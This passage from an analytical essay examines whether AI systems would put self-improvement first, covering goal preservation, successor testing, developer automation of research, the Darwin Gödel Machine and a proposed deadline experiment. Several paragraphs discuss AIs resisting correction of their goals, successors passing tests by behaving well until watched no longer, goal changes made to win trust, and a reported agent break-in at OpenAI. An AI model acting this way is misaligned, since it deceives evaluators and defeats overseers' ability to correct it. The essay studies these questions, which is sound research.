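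Salib agrees with earlier criticism that the assumptions are highly debatable. An AI could give its specialists different skills but the same goal, which would remove the conflict. Gans considers a version of this in which the power specialist's goal is to hand resources to the paperclip AI. He replies that the specialist could never be sure it had finished or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep using steel to accumulate power when that steel could have become paperclips. This reply works against a specialist whose goal is to hand over resources, but less well against one whose goal is paperclips, because that specialist would count the wasted steel as a loss.

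An AI might also learn the new skills itself instead of employing anyone. The outcome then depends on whether it can commit its later self to its original goal. Gans acknowledges that he can't answer this in his paper, and that if the AI can do so, it will go back to seeking power.

### Replies to Salib

**Some improvements don't change an AI's goals.** According to this reply, an AI therefore doesn't have to solve alignment before it can improve safely. The catalyst AI could add a chemistry database, or rewrite a slow calculation to give the same answers sooner. Neither change alters the weights that contain its learned goals. After a few such changes, it might be capable enough to check a riskier one.

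I think this is the strongest reply for an AI that can edit its own scaffold. Salib can answer that safe changes tend to bring limited gains. If the frozen weights limit how capable the AI can become, it will eventually have to choose between stopping at that limit and retraining. But that limit could be well above where the AI started.

**An AI may understand itself better than people understand it.** Salib assumes that alignment would be about as hard for AIs as it is for people. But human developers have to get their goals into a system that starts without any, whereas an AI that continues training from its own weights starts with a successor that already has its goals and only has to keep them from drifting. It can also give both versions thousands of choices and compare their answers, even if it can't find where either stores its goals.

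The comparison would be hard to interpret, though. A successor that is better at chemistry should choose different experiments, so the catalyst AI would have to work out whether those experiments are a better way of finding catalysts or a good way of doing something else. This gets harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

**The AI can test a successor before handing over to it.** In most of Salib's examples, the successor is free to act as soon as it exists. The catalyst AI could instead run its successor on old problems, without giving it access to the laboratory, and delete it if anything looked wrong.

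Suppose half of all successors have the wrong goal, and tests catch 80% of those without rejecting any good ones. Among the successors that pass, 17% (0.1/0.6) have the wrong goal, which is well below the one-third limit. But a capable successor might recognize the tests and behave well until they were over. If the tests caught only 20% of the bad successors, 44% of those that passed would have the wrong goal. That is above the limit, so the AI should not replace itself.

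**Competition may push an AI to improve itself.** This is an objection to the claim that AIs could resist improvement together. If 100 AIs each have a 99% chance of holding back, and they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. The others then have to reconsider. Suppose the catalyst AI expects a competitor's system to reduce the value of its work to 0.2 of its normal output unless it improves. If improving would remove that threat, the limit on p for an upgrade that triples output rises from 67% to 93%, or from 33% to 47% if a bad successor would also do damage.

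The 63% matters for whether an intelligence explosion happens, but it is little evidence of what a typical AI would do, because each of those 100 AIs was very likely to hold back.

**An AI may not consider what its successor will want.** Salib's argument assumes an AI that looks ahead and judges the future by its present goal. Many current agents may not do this. An agent asked to speed up a piece of code will probably rearrange the operations and check that the results still match, but it probably won't consider whether the code will help to train a competitor. Such an agent could take part in every step of building its successor without weighing the risk. It also wouldn't be improving itself for the sake of a long-term goal, so it supports neither the priority claim nor Salib's argument.

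### Agents that judge changes by their present goals

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out mathematically which agents keep their goals. In their model, every action affects the world and also selects the goal, or the rule for choosing actions, that the agent will use at the next step, so the agent can change itself in any way at any time. Whether and how it does so depends on how it values the future.

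Suppose the catalyst AI's goal gives each month a score between 0 and 1, and the AI expects to score 0.3 a month for ten months. It then finds that it can rewrite its goal so that every month scores 1 whatever happens. If it did, it would stop looking for catalysts.

| Type of agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have at the time | 3 | 10 |
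| Ignorant | By its present goal, as if it would go on acting the same way | 3 | 3 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how the changed system would act | 3 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself, so it might damage itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original goal.

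Even a very intelligent system will preserve its goal only if it can predict what a change to itself will do and judges the result by the goal it has now. Such a system would also resist its makers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal.

The proof covers only an agent that already chooses optimally, and such an agent has nothing to gain by becoming better at choosing. The catalyst AI is far from optimal, so self-improvement might be worthwhile for it, but the proof doesn't show whether it should improve itself.

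Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined agents that fall short in various ways. The worrying case is an agent that sometimes picks an action slightly worse than the best one. If its choices can be worse by up to ε (epsilon), and it values each step at γ (gamma) times the step before, the value it could lose from step t onward is as much as

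ε / γ^(t − 1)

up to the most that it could possibly achieve, which is 1/(1 − γ). The loss can grow because a discounting agent barely minds harm that lies far in the future. It may accept a change that looks almost free today and turns out to be very expensive when the time comes.

With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the most the agent could achieve is 10. It could lose 0.01 of that at the first step, 0.026 at the tenth, and all of it by step 67. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate version of the right goal never loses more than 0.2 from an error of the same size.

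These are worst cases for an agent that can change itself without limit and has nobody to correct it. Tětek and colleagues don't predict that real systems would do so badly. If each step takes a month, the catalyst AI's project ends long before the problem becomes serious. The problem would matter much more to an AI planning decades of self-improvement, which would also have the most time to benefit from improving first.

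Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that an agent that drops its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it does what the goal requires until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. This seems right to me if her goal is that the wall ends up blue. In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors accepts that an AI might preserve its goals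 for reasons other than instrumental rationality, such as being like people in this way.

The dispute affects both an AI's reason to protect its goal and its reason to improve itself. An AI that didn't mind losing its goal next month wouldn't need to worry about a successor with other aims, but it would also have little reason to spend this month preparing to pursue the goal more effectively.

An AI that cares about its present goal should sometimes change it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that this can happen if the AI expects the change to serve its old goal better, if it cares how others treat it, and if they can at least partly observe its goal. In the paper's example, an AI promises to reward Alice for being nice. Once Alice has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice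 knows this, so she is mean. If the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking the promise would work against the new goal, Alice can trust the promise and both do better.

The catalyst AI could be in a similar position. Suppose it thinks there is a 60% chance that the company will shut it down at the start because managers don't trust it to report safety problems. With its present goal, it can expect 40% of its planned output. If it visibly gave safety so much weight that its output fell by a fifth, and this removed the risk of a shutdown, it could expect 80%.

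Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to make such a bargain. But AIs in fierce competition might trade away almost all of their original goals to become acceptable partners. They would have trouble showing that the change will last, since an AI that can rewrite its goal once can presumably do it again. In the story that opens the paper, the AI searches its own code for a hidden mechanism that would restore its old goal.

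An AI in the catalyst AI's position might therefore have good reason to change its goal before improving its intelligence, especially if the company won't give it the access it needs to improve itself until the managers trust it.

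## Finding out who chooses, and what current systems do

If the catalyst AI spends its first two months improving itself, it may not have chosen to, even though the result would appear to support the priority claim. A manager may have put those two months in the project plan, or the software that runs the AI may begin every project with a round of improvement. In either case, the AI improved itself first because somebody had arranged it, and the sixth assumption, that the AI is the one that chooses, would be false.

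One way to find out is to change the deadline but keep the instructions the same. If the AI improved itself because it expected the gain to outweigh the delay, it should go straight to the chemistry when it has ten days instead of ten months. If it was following the manager's plan, it will keep improving itself until the manager changes the plan.

The priority claim is about the means an AI would use to reach its final goal, and the AI doesn't have to choose that goal itself. The company gave the catalyst AI its job, for example. Evidence that people set an AI's goals therefore doesn't refute the claim. Which goal they set matters more. An AI whose job is to build better AI will work on that from the first day, but this isn't evidence of what an AI with a different job would do.

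### What developers ask their systems to do

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers, reports that the leading AI companies increasingly give top priority to making AI better at programming and AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each company will soon have an AI workforce of hundreds of thousands, whose only objective will be to make itself smarter. Those AIs would put self-improvement first, but only because the company had given them no other task.

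The companies have their own instrumental reasons for wanting this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated research could make advanced AI cheaper, help solve alignment and produce defenses against dangerous systems. A developer that expects to be in business for many years can easily pass the kT test, so its own planning is enough to explain why improvement comes first.

*A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes companies that warn of the dangers of self-improving AI while working to build it. OpenAI writes that its reasons for automating research don't mean it should necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The pace of self-improvement therefore depends partly on competition and what these companies expect of one another,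 regardless of their models' goals.

Public statements about self-improvement can give a different impression. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes an Anthropic researcher who says recursive self-improvement, "in the broadest sense", is already happening, and reports OpenAI's announcement that a new coding model had helped build itself. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) notes that companies define the term differently. In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement includes a model fixing a bug in training code because an engineer asked it to.

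The figures companies published in September 2026 need the same care. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. ABC News explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Somebody still writes the prompt, and Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured.

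By the middle of August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human labor. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six kinds of work, starting with deciding what to work on, and found that high-level planning was still a minimal share. On its own, this is weak evidence that people make the decisions, because a one-line decision can direct thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

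Anthropic measured this more directly in sessions where people used its coding agent, Claude Code. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions, such as which files to change. People made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Whether to spend two months on self-improvement would be a planning decision. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions, so agents like it have some room to choose their means, though the average doesn't show how important those decisions were.

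People can also stop the work. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training and then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability, and their share of the chips fell by 59% within a week. About 85% of the freed chip capacity went to training other models. The agents had no say in either decision. But the break-in shows that agents don't always follow their instructions, so a checker should look at what they did as well as what people told them to do. OpenAI doesn't describe the incident as an attempt at self-improvement.

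Even a real difference in how people and AIs spend resources can be hard to interpret. KSL reports that in a sample week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work, compared with 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. This could be because Claude leans towards safety when it has some choice, or because researchers hand over more of their safety projects.

This division of labor may not last. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Fortune (2026) reports that such a system could set its own research questions. Anthropic has tested how well models choose the next step in research. It showed them the work leading up to 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor direction, and asked what they would do next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April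 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. An AI with this skill would be more useful for setting research directions, but we still wouldn't know whether an AI given a different job would choose to do AI research to help with that job.

### A loop that makes the choice in advance

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of Zhang and colleagues that tests changes to a coding agent instead of proving them, is a good case to work through because its code and rules are public. It starts with one agent, which consists of a frozen language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round then has four steps:

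1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents that score well and have few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming problems and proposes one new feature.
3. The system gives the proposal back to the parent as a programming task, and the parent writes the feature into its own code. The result is a new agent.
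4. The system tests the new agent, first on ten problems and then on more if it does well. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

Over 80 rounds, Zhang and colleagues raised the best agent's score from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The changes were ordinary good engineering. The agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole file, to try a problem several times, and to have a model pick the best attempt.

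Two further results suggest that self-improvement contributed to the gains and that the gains were real. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every change, scores rose at first but soon leveled off. The improved scaffold also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of problems and the improved one 59.5%.

The model's weights stay frozen, and the agents can't change the rules for picking parents and keeping the archive. In the Polyglot runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, while the agents used a different model, o3-mini, during the tests, so "self-improvement" here meant improving the scaffold.

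An agent in this loop has to add a feature and can choose only which one. It has no deadline and no other work to do. The filter in the last step also removes any agent that loses the ability to edit code, so all the survivors can keep improving themselves, whatever their preferences.

Suppose the agent did have another job, such as a long queue of problems like those in SWE-bench. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and made the agent 2.5 times as successful. By the rule for a single upgrade, the run would be worth doing first if the agent had more than about three weeks and two days left. An agent weighing the options would skip the run with two and a half weeks left and do it with four. The Darwin Gödel Machine would do the same thing in both cases because its loop ignores the time left, so its success is almost no evidence about what the agent would choose, though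 it is good evidence that a scaffold can be an extendible method.

Later systems have loosened some of the restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes how the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that covers all of an agent's descendants. *Hyperagents* (2026) goes further by combining the part that does tasks and the part that makes changes in one editable program, so an agent can rewrite how it makes later changes. But it keeps the earlier system's growing archive, and with it the arrangement in which agents exist to produce better agents.

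Live-SWE-Agent, another system in the survey, is closer to what a checker needs because it changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a software problem. Any time it spends on improvement is then time away from the job, and a checker could see from the session record when it turned from one to the other. The checker would still have to find out whether the agent's instructions tell it to build tools. Also, an agent that improves itself partway through a job hasn't put improvement first in the plainest sense.

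### What models write and what they do

Researchers have also looked for instrumental goals in language models more directly, at first with questionnaires. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models' answers expressed more desire to acquire resources and to keep their goals. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and a model's answers can express a desire that it never acts on.

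Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes such behavior more likely. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers have released versions from many points in its training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favor the better of two answers, and finally to solve problems that a program can check. The researchers gave 16 of the released versions the same 76 tasks, covering evading shutdown, hacking, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each response contained reasoning of this kind.

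| Version of the model | Responses with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% (19 of 76) |
| After learning to favor better answers | 38.2% (29 of 76) |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% (35 of 76) |
| Step 800 | 22.4% (17 of 76) |
| Final version | 11.8% (9 of 76) |

If reinforcement learning steadily pushed models towards instrumental goals, the last version should have the highest rate. The fall from the first version to the last is unlikely to be chance, since 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and only three started. The rate also fell for a larger model in the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

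The peak is less certain. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same responses, the two judges agreed 88% of the time on the final version but only 55% of the time at step 200, close to the 50% expected if both had tossed coins. Some of the later responses may also have been cut off before the model got to a plan. The researchers limited every response to 1,024 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), and Salvaggio points out that this kind of training leads models to write longer responses.

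The choice of behaviors is a bigger limitation for the priority claim, because none of the six is improving one's own abilities. Running copies comes closest, but making copies is one of the alternatives to self-improvement. The benchmark also scores only what a model writes, and a model gives up nothing by writing about a plan. An AI's choice to improve itself before starting its job is informative because the AI has to give up working time to do it.

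The models in AllocBench could build only a few tools, so they had to give something up, but the experiment didn't limit their time. Neither AllocBench nor the study by Alparslan and colleagues tested whether an AI with a job and a deadline would spend some of its time becoming more capable.

### A test of the choice itself

A direct test would give an agent a job, a fixed budget and a deadline at which the run ends. The job could be a long queue of old catalyst problems, scored only by how many the agent solves in time. The agent could also choose to improve itself, for example through a training run on its own weights. The experimenters would measure the gain from this beforehand and tell the agent. They would then vary the deadline and the size of the gain to see whether the agent chose self-improvement more often when it would help solve more problems by the deadline.

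Suppose the upgrade takes two hours. The table shows how much work the agent would do in each case, counting an hour of work at its original ability as one unit. The three gains correspond to improvement rates (k) of 0.05, 0.125 and 0.5 per hour.

| Hours to the deadline | No upgrade | Upgrade adds 10% | Upgrade adds 25% | Upgrade adds 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 6 | 6 | 4.4 | 5 | 8 |
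| 12 | 12 | 11 | 12.5 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 30.8 | 35 | 56 |

The upgrade is worth making in six of the twelve cases. An agent that made it in those six and skipped it in the others would be treating self-improvement as an investment. If it made the upgrade every time, even with three hours left, it would be following a habit or valuing improvement for its own sake. An agent that never made it would be a counterexample to the priority claim in the six cases where the upgrade is worth making.

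A second version should add another way to raise output, because the claim is that the AI would choose intelligence over other useful things. For example, two hours spent requesting more chips might raise output by 50%, while two hours of self-improvement might raise it by 25%. An agent with twelve hours left would finish 15 units of work if it requested chips and 12.5 if it improved itself. The experimenters could then swap the two gains. An agent that picks self-improvement both times prefers it for some reason other than getting more work done.

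In a third version, the agent would have to discover the gain for itself, perhaps by spending some of its resources on a short trial. This is closer to the catalyst AI's position. It also separates bad estimates of the rate of improvement from bad choices made when the rate is known.

The experimenters should also describe each case to a fresh copy of the agent and ask what it would do. If the copies describe the right plan and the working agents don't follow it, the agent's answers to such questions are a poor guide to how it will act.

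With 20 runs of each of the twelve cases, the first version would take about 3,060 agent-hours. Anthropic used about $18,000 of compute over 800 agent-hours in one of its research projects. At that rate, the test would cost around $69,000, which many research groups could afford. If the agent chose the upgrade in 80% of the 120 runs where upgrading is worthwhile, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. For a single case, it would be about 18 points.

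The wording of the task could make the results misleading. An agent that reads about exactly one optional upgrade may assume that it is supposed to use it, so the experimenters could list the upgrade among several other options, such as backups and extra documentation, and shuffle the order between runs. They should also vary the upgrade's name. Developers train models to give careful answers about self-improvement, so an agent might turn down a "self-improvement module" but accept the same thing when it is called a "calibration run". The difference between the two acceptance rates would show how much the name affects the result.

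Training that rewards preparation is harder to rule out as an explanation. Coding agents may have learned to set up tools and write tests before they start because this usually raised their scores. Such an agent could choose the upgrade without weighing it. One check is to offer an option that takes two hours and doesn't improve the score, and to tell the agent this. An agent that often picks it anyway is preparing out of habit.

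An agent with a poor sense of time would ignore the deadline regardless of its goals. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on open-ended research had this problem. Showing the agent a clock would help. The experimenters could also run the same cases with an investment that doesn't change the agent, such as building a faster simulator. If the agent ignores the deadline there too, the problem is its planning in general, and the experimenters can't learn much about self-improvement from the test.

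The scoring has to reward only the job. If the agent knows someone will measure its abilities afterward, becoming more capable is part of the job, as it is in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The experimenters also shouldn't adjust the agent's instructions to make its choices match the table, because they would then be making the choices themselves.

The result applies to an agent together with its tools and instructions, so the company would need to test the catalyst AI in the setup it uses in practice, and test it again after changing the model or the prompt. Some test runs should be longer, because an agent that plans well in a thirty-hour run may still plan badly in a ten-month one.
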